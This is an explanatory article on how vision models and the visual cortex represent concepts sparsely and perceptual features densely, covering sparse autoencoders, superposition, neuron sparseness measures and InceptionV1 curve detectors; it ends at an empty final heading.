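# Sparse concepts, dense percepts: how vision models represent what is in an image and how it looks

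## What it means for a representation to be sparse, and at which level

In machine learning, a representation is the set of numbers that a model computes from an input and then uses in place of it. A representation is sparse when only a few of the features it could contain are active for any one input, and dense when many are active at once. For vision models, whether a representation is sparse depends on which features one counts. A photograph of a rabbit in snow contains only a handful of the thousands of things that a modern vision model can recognise, so it is sparse in concepts. But every part of the photograph has brightness, colour and a position in the frame, which makes it dense in perceptual features.

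No single paper introduced this contrast. It combines ideas from sparse coding, which began as a theory of the visual cortex; interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent; and image compression, where engineers must decide how to allocate bits. Testing whether the activations of trained networks follow the contrast requires stricter definitions of "sparse" than the everyday one.

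### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network processes an image in layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. The *activation* at a layer is the vector of numbers it outputs. A vision transformer, a common design for large vision models, first cuts the image into small squares called patches. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches yields a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has its own vector at every layer, the *patch token*, and one extra vector, the *summary token* (often written CLS), gathers information about the whole image.

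A single number in such a vector rarely means much by itself, so researchers look for directions instead. Suppose the space of activations has one direction for "rabbit" and another for "snow". The activation for the photograph would then be some amount of the rabbit direction plus some amount of the snow direction, plus contributions from whatever else is in the picture. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a standard vision transformer in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the vector for a picture of an elephant to the vector for a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a real dog, a real cat and the pair together. Over ten examples, the effect was statistically clear in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels. This is a small sample, but the result is what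 one would expect if an activation is a sum of parts.

A *concept* is a kind of thing or property that most images lack, such as "rabbit" or "snow". A *perceptual feature* is a low-level visual quantity, such as brightness, orientation or position, that has some value in nearly every region of an image.

A *dictionary* is a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct activations. It usually has many more directions than an activation has numbers, so many different weighted sums can produce the same activation. Sparse coding means favoring a sum that uses few directions.

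### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the right dictionary in advance, so researchers learn one from data. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of the large one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into a code $z$ of $n$ numbers, with $n$ much larger than $d$:

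$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and the function ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

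The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts all these weights together to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. An entry that contributes little to the copy raises the penalty more than it lowers the reconstruction loss, so training drives it to zero.

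The penalty depends on how strongly each entry is active as well as whether it is active, so it also shrinks every value in the code. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and trained on the reconstruction loss alone. They used this rule to train an autoencoder with 16 million entries on the activations of the language model GPT-4.

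Two numbers describe how an autoencoder performs. The *active-feature count*, or L0, is the number of non-zero entries in the code for one input. *Reconstruction fidelity*, written R² or "explained variance", is the share of the variation in the activations that the code reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always equals the average activation.

Under a top-k rule, researchers choose the number of active features, so they cannot report it as a finding about the network. A fixed $k$ can also be wrong for part of the data. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made artificial data in which some concepts needed more dimensions than others. Top-k autoencoders poorly reconstructed concepts that needed more than $k$ dimensions, while autoencoders without a fixed count adapted to some degree.

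### Sparse in which dictionary, at what fidelity, counted over what

The number of active features is hard to interpret without knowing the dictionary. Suppose, as an invented example, that a set of activations varies only in angle, so that the activations lie on a circle, and that all angles are equally common. The dictionary entries are evenly spaced around the circle, and the code may use only positive weights. Simple trigonometry then gives the following results.

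| Entries in the dictionary | Entries active at once | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.997 |

The circle is the same in every row, but the code is sparser with 36 entries than with four. With four entries, a perfect copy needs two active at a time. With 36, a nearly perfect copy needs only one, because some entry is always within five degrees of any point on the circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the many-entry solution *tiling*, in which each entry covers a short stretch of a continuous shape. They contrast it with *capture*, in which one small group of entries stays active over the whole shape and the values inside the group vary.

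Sparsity becomes trivial if the dictionary is infinitely wide. Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary could reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active entry, because it would have an entry for every possible activation, but it would have no interesting structure. A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many entries are in use. In their tests, up to 90% of entries stopped activating entirely during training when no countermeasures were taken.

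The table also shows that sparsity depends on the fidelity required, since the 4-entry dictionary looks twice as sparse if capturing 82% of the variation is enough. How much fidelity is enough depends on the use. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) coarsened the activations of the vision model DINOv3 step by step and measured performance on three tasks. Performance at classifying images and marking out the objects in them hardly dropped with R² as low as about 0.8. Estimating depth, which every visible surface has, needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

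Sparsity also depends on the unit over which active features are counted. For language models, researchers train the autoencoder on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as *Latent Terms* (2026) describes. The visual counterpart is the patch, but active features can also be counted over the whole image, and the two counts may differ enormously. An image of 196 patches with ten active features each has ten active features in total if every patch has the same ten, and 1,960 if no two patches share any. Real images fall in between, so the number of features per image can't be compared with the number per patch unless someone has measured the overlap.

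### Three meanings of "dense"

"Dense" has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments about whether vision models are sparse can go wrong by sliding between them.

"Dense" can describe the code for an input, when many features are active at once and L0, the number of active features, is high. It can describe a feature that is active on a large share of all inputs. It can also describe the state of an active feature, when specifying that state takes several numbers instead of a single strength. Colour, for example, takes about three numbers, while brightness takes one.

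The average number of active features per input, or L0, equals the sum of the frequencies of all features in the dictionary. If a dictionary of 10,000 features has an L0 of 20, every feature could be active on 0.2% of inputs. Alternatively, ten features could be active on every input, with the other 9,990 together adding an average of ten more. Only the second dictionary contains *always-on features*, which are active on nearly every input, and the L0 alone doesn't reveal them.

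In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied frequently active features in language models. They called a feature dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens, a much looser standard than always being active. Many researchers had suspected that such features were accidents of training. Sun and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of rarely active features, the dense features reappeared. Dense features therefore seem to reflect the activations themselves rather than a flaw in the autoencoder.

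One family of these features tracks a token's position in its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may well store position in every activation because position always matters to the prediction. The same reasoning applies to images, since a patch always has a position too, but their evidence is about text.

They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder whose code has no negative numbers needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A scale from "darker than average" to "lighter than average" would show up as two features, each active about half the time. A search for features active on 99% of inputs would therefore miss it, even though the quantity is always present.

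### Which factors are present, and where within each

We can expect concepts to be represented more sparsely than perceptual features such as brightness, because most concepts are absent from any given image. Klindt and colleagues assume this in their model of the world, where each image contains only a small subset of all possible objects. A concept therefore has an "off" state and is usually in it. Brightness has no clear "off" state. A black surface has a low brightness, which is a value like any other, and a model needs to record it to tell a coal cellar from a snowfield.

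Bhalla and colleagues give a formal model with room for both halves, the *additive mixture of manifolds*, and Fel and colleagues apply it to vision. An activation is a sum of contributions from a few active factors:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \qquad |S| \ll M$$

Here $M$ is the number of factors the network can represent, and $S$ is the set of factors active for this input, whose size $|S|$ is much smaller than $M$. Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a manifold, a smooth shape of few dimensions such as a line, a circle or a curved sheet, inside the much higher-dimensional space of activations. The contribution $m_i$ is one point on that shape. If every shape is a ray from the origin, then $m_i$ is a fixed direction times a strength, and the formula reduces to the case that ordinary sparse autoencoders assume, with one direction per concept.

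Describing an activation under this model means specifying which factors are present and where the point lies on each factor's shape. The choice of factors is sparse, because only a few out of thousands are present. The location within a factor is dense, because all of an active factor's coordinates have values. For example, a hypothetical "rabbit's ear" factor with coordinates for tilt and lighting would be inactive for a picture without rabbits, but whenever it was active, both coordinates would have values. Fel and colleagues conclude that a method for decomposing activations should penalise the number of active factors but not the values within them. They build *block-sparse featurizers*, which do this by switching groups of dictionary directions on or off together.

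Perceptual features can enter this formula either as coordinates inside a concept, like the lighting on the ear, or as separate factors that belong to $S$ for every input, like the position of a patch. Both are consistent with the formula, provided the permanent members of $S$ are few compared with $M$. The formula doesn't determine which occurs in a trained network, but the two would look different in a sparse autoencoder, where only the second would produce always-on features.

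Both teams offer the formula as a working hypothesis. Neither claims that the activations of real networks satisfy it exactly.

### A worked example in bits

One can put rough numbers on the contrast by asking how many bits it takes to write each half down. All the figures here are invented for illustration. Let a model have 10,000 concepts, and let an image contain 5 of them. The number of ways to choose 5 things out of 10,000 is about $8.3 \times 10^{17}$, so singling out one choice costs

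$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{5} \approx 60 \text{ bits.}$$

Now let each of the 196 patches have three perceptual values, say brightness and two numbers for colour, with 8 bits for each value. There is nothing to choose here, because every patch has all three, and the whole cost lies in the values:

$$196 \times 3 \times 8 = 4{,}704 \text{ bits.}$$

Describing an image's appearance takes nearly 80 times as many bits as listing its contents. The gap remains large even if the list gives each of the five concepts an 8-bit strength and an 8-bit grid location, which brings the list's total to about 140 bits.

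The unit of counting does change the comparison. Naming 5 concepts out of 10,000 separately for each patch takes 196 times about 60 bits, or about 11,700 bits, which is more than the 4,704 bits for the colours. A sensible code would need fewer bits for both, since neighbouring patches mostly show the same things and tend to have similar colours. Concepts take far fewer bits than colours when one counts over the whole image, but their advantage is much less clear patch by patch.

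Fel and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the number of bits needed to specify which factors are active. These bits are one part of an activation's *description length*, the total number of bits needed to transmit it at a stated fidelity.

### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Sparsity also affects how many features a layer can represent. A layer with $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more than $d$ features in such a layer when the features are sparse. They call this *superposition*. They note that others had speculated about it and that it is closely related to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has components.

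Their network squeezes $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to get them back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features matter more to the loss than others. The network has two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features are never zero, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

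The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. If "rabbit" pushes a single number up and "submarine" pushes it down, a reading of +0.8 means a rabbit. The read-out for "submarine" is −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero, so no submarine is reported. When both are present, the number holds only the difference between them. A rabbit at 0.8 and a submarine at 0.3 are read as a rabbit at 0.5 and no submarine, and at equal strength they cancel and both are lost. Rabbits and submarines hardly ever appear in the same photograph, so the network loses almost nothing. But if brightness and height in the frame shared a number, every reading would be the difference of the two, because every patch has both, and neither could be recovered.

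Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the *interference* it causes, which is the false signal that one feature produces in the read-out of another when their directions are not at right angles. For a version of the network without the ReLU the loss is approximately

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

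where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises as their directions overlap, and in this linear version it always outweighs the gain from squeezing in an extra one. ReLU changes the balance because it removes negative interference for free whenever only one feature is active. How often that happens depends on sparsity. With five independent features, two or more are active together about 26% of the time at 80% sparsity and about 8% of the time at 90%. With dense features it is all of the time.

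In a variation on the experiment, Elhage and colleagues began with five equally sparse features in a pentagon and then made one of them active more often. The other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer instead, the others moved closer. If real vision models behave in the same way, one would expect a small number of frequently active directions to be well separated from the others, and a great many rare ones to be crowded into the remaining space. There would be room for this because perceptual features are few, while concepts are many. In the manifold model, where a factor may take up several dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the dimensions of all the factors add up to more than $d$.

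How much real networks rely on superposition is in dispute. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence, neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One often-cited neuron in an image model fires for both fox faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata takes it to be a detector of pointed things, which also fires for cats' faces and pool tables. He attributes the confusion to "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues" in an essay quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings of single neurons can ever guarantee a complete picture. This dispute is about what neurons in trained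 networks do, and it does not change the geometric point that if a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, those features should seldom be active together.

### A difference of degree

The line between a concept and a perceptual feature is not sharp. A feature's frequency can range from nearly zero to one, and the 10% cutoff that Sun and colleagues chose is a convention. "Outdoors" would ordinarily count as a concept, yet it may be true of half the photographs in a collection.

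A network might represent colour sparsely, densely, or both ways. Klindt and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for a ball from the vector for a pink ball left something close to a direction for "pink". Adding this to the vector for an elephant gave approximately the vector for a pink elephant. Pink in this sense is sparse, because it is either present or absent and is usually absent. Hue, the scale on which pink is one value, is dense because every coloured surface has a hue.

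Edges are an even harder case because they are the standard example of a low-level feature. Elhage and colleagues justify their assumption that features are sparse by observing that most positions in an image do not contain a horizontal edge, a curve, or a dog's head, and they treat all three alike. A horizontal edge is rare at any single position, but a whole photograph almost certainly contains one, while a dog's head remains unlikely. Orientation counts as a perceptual feature because most textured surfaces have one, but it is weak where there is no texture. A patch of clear sky has a brightness and a colour, but no edge and hardly any orientation.

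## The visual cortex: sparse codes for edges and for people

Sparse coding began as a theory about neurons. Its best-known success concerns edges, which don't fit neatly into a contrast between sparse concepts and dense percepts. In 1961, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow suggested that the early stages of the senses recode their input to transmit it with as few spikes as possible, spikes being the electrical pulses neurons use to communicate. Sparse coding grew out of this proposal, now known as the *efficient coding hypothesis*. Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so a separate signal for each point would be mostly repetition. A code that fits the statistics of natural scenes can leave out the repetition and save energy.

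### Learning edges from photographs

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned a version of this idea into a learning procedure, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. They treated a patch of an image, $I(x,y)$, as a weighted sum of small patterns of light and dark, $\phi_i(x,y)$, with weights $a_i$. The patterns are a dictionary in the sense of the previous section. Olshausen and Field looked for the patterns and weights that minimise

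$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes the weights, where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a function such as $|x|$ or $\log(1+x^2)$. Both functions give a smaller penalty when a patch's energy is concentrated in a few weights than when it is spread over many. Under $\log(1+x^2)$, for example, the penalty is 1.6 for a single weight of 2 and 2.8 for four weights of 1, which have the same sum of squares.

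Training alternates between searching for the best weights for each patch, with the patterns held fixed, and changing the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The sparse autoencoder descends from this method but replaces the search with a single pass through an encoder.

Olshausen and Field took 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest and learned 192 patterns from them. Most of the patterns were a light strip beside a dark one, at a particular place, angle and width. They resemble the receptive fields of *simple cells* in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field that the cell responds to, along with the arrangement of light and dark there that activates it. The objective contains nothing about edges, so the resemblance suggests that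 V1 cells may also be suited to describing natural scenes sparsely.

The sparsity of the code depends heavily on the penalty. Principal component analysis, which has no such penalty, finds the patterns that capture the most variance. On natural images, these patterns extend across the whole patch, and nearly every patch contains some amount of each. The same pixels therefore have a dense description in one dictionary and a sparse one in another, so a low-level code doesn't have to be dense.

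This result is weaker evidence against dense percepts than it first looks. Before training, Olshausen and Field filtered out each photograph's average brightness and damped gradual changes in brightness. This largely removed the perceptual quantity that most clearly lacks an "off" state. The learned patterns are also very specific. For example, "an edge at 40 degrees in the upper left" is absent from most patches, even though most textured patches have some orientation. Bhalla and colleagues would call this tiling.

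The match with real cells was also imperfect. The review *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* describes the criticism that some early models produced only stereotyped edge detectors, while real V1 receptive fields are more varied. Rehn and Sommer obtained the missing variety by limiting the number of active neurons instead of their average activity. Top-k autoencoders also limit the number of active units, while autoencoders with an L1 penalty constrain average activity.

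### How to measure sparseness in neurons

Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, collected the responses of 674 monkey cells to 806 photographs of objects. If these responses are put in a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each cell, each column shows a cell's *lifetime sparseness*, or how few pictures it responds to, and each row shows *population sparseness*, or how few cells respond to one picture.

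Neurons rarely fall completely silent, so counting non-zero responses would make nearly every cell count as active. Rolls and Treves (1997) describe a measure that uses the firing rates themselves. For the rates $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of one cell to $n$ stimuli, it is

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when the cell fires equally to every stimulus and $1/n$ when it fires to only one of $n$ stimuli, so a *low* value means a sparse response. Suppose a cell fires at 30, 22, 20, 20 and 20 spikes per second to five pictures. The mean is 22.4, and its square is 501.8. The mean of the squares is 516.8, so $a = 0.97$, which is almost as dense as possible. If the cell fires at 20 spikes per second with no picture, subtracting this spontaneous rate leaves 10, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The square of the mean is then 5.76 and the mean of the squares is 20.8, so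 $a = 0.28$.

The choice makes a large difference for real cells too. Rolls and Tovee (1995) measured cells in monkeys that responded to many faces, and more than twice as strongly to their best face as to their best non-face. Over 68 stimuli (23 faces and 45 other images), the average was 0.65 with the raw rates and 0.33 after subtracting the spontaneous rate.

A simpler measure is the share of responses that exceed half of the cell's peak. In the invented example, the responses to all five pictures exceed that threshold with the raw rates, but only one does after the subtraction. Sparseness figures from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless the laboratories used the same baseline and threshold.

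### How sparse is V1?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, counted active cells directly. They used a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires, and filmed 1,225 cells in one macaque and 982 in another while the animals viewed 2,250 patches of natural scenes. For a given image, on average only about six cells in the first animal and four in the second exceeded half of their peak response, or just under 0.5% of the cells. The average cell passed that threshold for the same percentage of the images. The two percentages have to match, because both equal the share of all cell-image pairs that pass the threshold, though Tang and colleagues present the match as agreement between population and lifetime sparseness.

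They then trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey was looking at, to test how much information the few strong responses carry. Using all the cells, the decoder was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it was right 28% and 21% of the time. But reaching 99% of the accuracy it had with all the cells took the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other. As with dictionaries, how sparse the code is depends on the fidelity required.

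Electrode recordings show less extreme sparseness. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 443 cells in V1 and 205 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. They trained a neural network to predict each cell's responses and used it to estimate the cell's responses to 1.2 million photographs. They then measured the skewness of these predicted responses, which is high when a cell is nearly silent for most images and fires strongly to a few. Skewness varied along a continuum in both areas, and most cells, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4, fell below the cutoff the team chose for calling a cell sparse.

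These non-sparse cells tend to fire steadily even when the screen is plain grey. One kind of pattern raises their firing rate and another lowers it. Because its baseline is raised, a single neuron can represent the whole scale between the two patterns, whereas a sparse autoencoder would need a pair of opposed features. Most of this evidence comes from predicted responses, though the predictions agreed reasonably well with recorded responses to test images.

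Both studies can be right. Tang and colleagues filmed one superficial layer, where the cells are small and tightly packed. They argue that electrodes have trouble isolating single cells there over several hours. Their own method measures changes from a baseline, so it misses steady firing, as in the worked example. V1 seems to contain some extremely selective cells and many broadly responsive ones, and the measured proportions seem to depend on the recording method.

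### Many dimensions in V1

*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019) gives evidence that V1 activity in mice varies along many dimensions, rather than repeating a few perceptual quantities, such as local brightness and orientation, across many cells. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 cells at once while the mice viewed 2,800 natural images. They then divided the population's responses into principal components, the independent directions of variation in order of size. The variance of the *n*th component fell off as roughly $1/n$, whereas a code built from a few shared quantities would show a steep drop after the first few components. If the $1/n$ rule held exactly over 2,800 components, the first ten would account for about a third of the variance and the first hundred for about 60%.

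Natural images also have a power law, but the $1/n$ decline persisted when the team removed that power law from the stimuli, so the decline did not simply come from the images. The team also proved that if the variance declined more slowly, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the response.

A neural code can be high-dimensional without being sparse. If each image excites a different small group of cells, the responses are sparse and spread over many dimensions. But they can span just as many dimensions if every cell responds to every image, provided the cells respond differently. Stringer and colleagues' results therefore rule out a low-dimensional perceptual code, but they don't show how many cells each image activates.

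Later work disputes the exact shape of the decline. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* used new methods for separating signal from noise and found that a broken power law fits mouse V1 better, with the later components shrinking faster than Stringer and colleagues had thought. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) estimates that responses to natural images have about 150 dimensions. In people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports a power law that extends over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. These estimates differ greatly, but all are well above three or four dimensions.

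### Cells that respond to one person

The most famous sparse responses to concepts come from the human *medial temporal lobe*, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, which lets researchers record from single cells in people who are awake. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues did this with eight patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They first showed each patient around 90 pictures of people, places, animals and objects, and later showed several different pictures of whatever had made a cell respond.

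One hippocampal unit (a cell, or a few cells that the electrode cannot tell apart) fired in response to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else. Another fired in response to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Of the 993 units recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently across different pictures of the same person or thing.

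The responsive units fired to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Including the 861 units that responded to nothing lowers the average to roughly 0.4%. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues made a more careful estimate of about 0.54% in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006). They calculated how probable the observed numbers of responding units and effective pictures would be at each possible level of sparseness. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, a typical cell would respond to some 50 to 150 of them. If the region has about a billion cells, around five million would respond to Jennifer Aniston. The "grandmother cell" of popular accounts, by contrast, is a single neuron devoted to one person.

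Sampling affects these numbers in more than one way:

- Electrodes detect only cells that fire. Missing the silent ones makes the active share look too large.
- The researchers chose many pictures of celebrities and of things that the patient knew well, which probably produced more responses than a random selection would have.
- A small set of pictures makes each cell look more exclusive than it is. A cell that responds to 0.5% of all things will respond to none of 90 random pictures about 64% of the time. When it does respond, it will respond to exactly one about four times in five, and so look like a cell for that one thing.

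The first two biases suggest that the true share of active cells is below 0.54%. The third is a reason not to take the name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" literally.

### The same share of cells, different selectivity

The estimate for people in the medial temporal lobe is close to the one Tang and colleagues found for small image patches in V1, as they noted. The two studies used different thresholds, so the match means little by itself. But the similarity is hard to reconcile with the simple view that the brain starts with a dense code for appearance and ends with a sparse code for content.

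A fairer test applies the same measure to neighbouring areas. The *ventral stream*, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). In *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness along the Ventral Visual Stream*, Rust and DiCarlo (2012) compared V4 with IT in macaques and found closely matched average sparseness. In both areas, the average cell exceeded half its peak firing rate for about 10% of natural images.

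Their explanation is that two changes cancel out. IT cells are more selective for *conjunctions*, combinations of features in a particular arrangement, so they respond to fewer images. But they also tolerate more variation in position and size, which brings the number back up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a V4 cell responds to one curve in one place, and that 10% of images have it. A cell that also requires a second curve, equally common and unrelated to the first, would respond to 1%. If that cell accepts the pair in any of ten places, and each place has an independent 1% chance of containing it, the cell responds to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. It then responds to almost as many images as the V4 cell, but to a more complex pattern and in more positions.

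Other recordings support both parts of this account. In *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase*, Rust and DiCarlo (2010) found that scrambling an image disturbed responses in IT more than in V4. IT was also better at distinguishing objects when their position, size or background changed. Within V4, Sharpee and colleagues (2013) found that cells tuned to tighter curves tolerated smaller shifts in position. Karantzas and colleagues extended the comparison to V1, where they found lifetime sparseness similar to that in V4.

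Researchers disagree about whether sparseness stays level from one stage to the next. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response Properties* describes a model in which cells become more selective among images at each stage, and cites experimental reports of the same trend in the cortex. Memory regions beyond IT may also be sparser than IT. Part of the wide gap between 10% and 0.5% must come from different criteria for what counts as a response.

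If the share of active cells stays about the same, levels differ mainly in what the cells respond to and what doesn't affect them. A V1 cell may respond to a border at one orientation, within a region less than a degree of visual angle across, whether the border belongs to a rabbit or a kettle. The Jennifer Aniston unit responds to who is in the picture, regardless of viewpoint, lighting or hairstyle. Both can be silent most of the time. Finding the contrast between concepts and percepts in the cortex therefore requires looking at the quantities that groups of cells represent together, because orientation can be present nearly everywhere in a scene while each cell tuned to one orientation in one place is usually quiet.

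Rust and DiCarlo (2012) found that sparser cells were less tolerant, but *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (2016) found that sparser IT cells were more tolerant, using a different measure: whether a cell keeps the same order of preference among shapes when their size changes, even if its firing rate changes. Sparseness correlated with this kind of tolerance at 0.55 for size, 0.39 for position and 0.33 for orientation. A cell that is tolerant in this sense does not necessarily ignore size. It can prefer the same shape at every size and still fire more for a large one than for a small one, so its rate carries information about both shape and size.

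## InceptionV1: one curve feature split among many detectors

Like V1, artificial networks contain groups of units tuned to different orientations, and researchers can record every unit in such a group and test it with any stimulus they draw. The best-studied group is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained to sort photographs into ImageNet categories. Researchers have described its response to curves as ten neurons, as a larger set of dictionary entries, and as a single block. All three describe the same network, so the number of "curve features" depends on how one divides up its activations.

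### Ten neurons with different orientations

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same neurons at every position in the image. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to curved boundaries. Each responds most strongly to curves in one orientation. Orientation runs through a full 360 degrees, because a smile-shaped curve turned by 180 degrees becomes a frown. As a curve turns away from one neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron's response falls off in a bell shape, and the response of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rises.

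The team measured this tuning with artificial curves. The most effective ones raised the neurons' responses up to 24 standard deviations above their average for real images, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. For one neuron, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. Strong responses came reliably from curves, but weak responses were far more common and came from curves much less consistently. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to noisy images and to labelling errors, since many of the photographs contained faint curves that are easy to miss.

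This neuron fired in only 11% of cases because many positions in an image have no curve, and where there is one, it usually faces another way. Curves are fairly sparse, but every curve has an orientation. In the additive manifold model, whether there is a curve corresponds to presence, and its orientation corresponds to location.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another family in InceptionV1, whose neurons respond where fine detail meets coarse detail. Like the curve detectors, each neuron covers a limited range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle. The idea that such a family represents one variable is older than block methods. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) calls the orientation of a curve a "tuning dimension" of the curve neurons, meaning a path through the activations along which one attribute of the stimulus changes.

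One layer later, in 4a, it is harder to tell whether a neuron represents an abstract shape or a real-world object. One neuron there looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues regard this layer as a transition where choosing between the two is a judgement call.

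### Filling the gaps with a sparse autoencoder

The ten neurons leave gaps in the circle of orientations, including two large ones at the top. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing detectors by training sparse autoencoders on five early layers. For layer 3b, the dictionary had eight times as many entries as the activation vectors had dimensions. Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered.

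A dictionary entry can fill a gap because it is a direction that combines many neurons. For example, adding the outputs of a neuron tuned to 30 degrees and one tuned to 70 can produce a response that peaks at 50, if the two tuning curves are broad enough. The new feature then reveals something the neurons already represented jointly.

Gorton also used the autoencoder to decompose a double curve neuron. It split mainly into three features, one for each of the neuron's two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This would be expected if two unrelated orientations were sharing a neuron through superposition.

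Splitting a double curve neuron into its two orientations is a clear gain, because the orientations have no special connection. Adding detectors between neighbouring orientations is less clearly a gain, because there is no natural point at which to stop. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a total, so we can't tell from it how many curve features the autoencoder found.

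### How a block-sparse featurizer works

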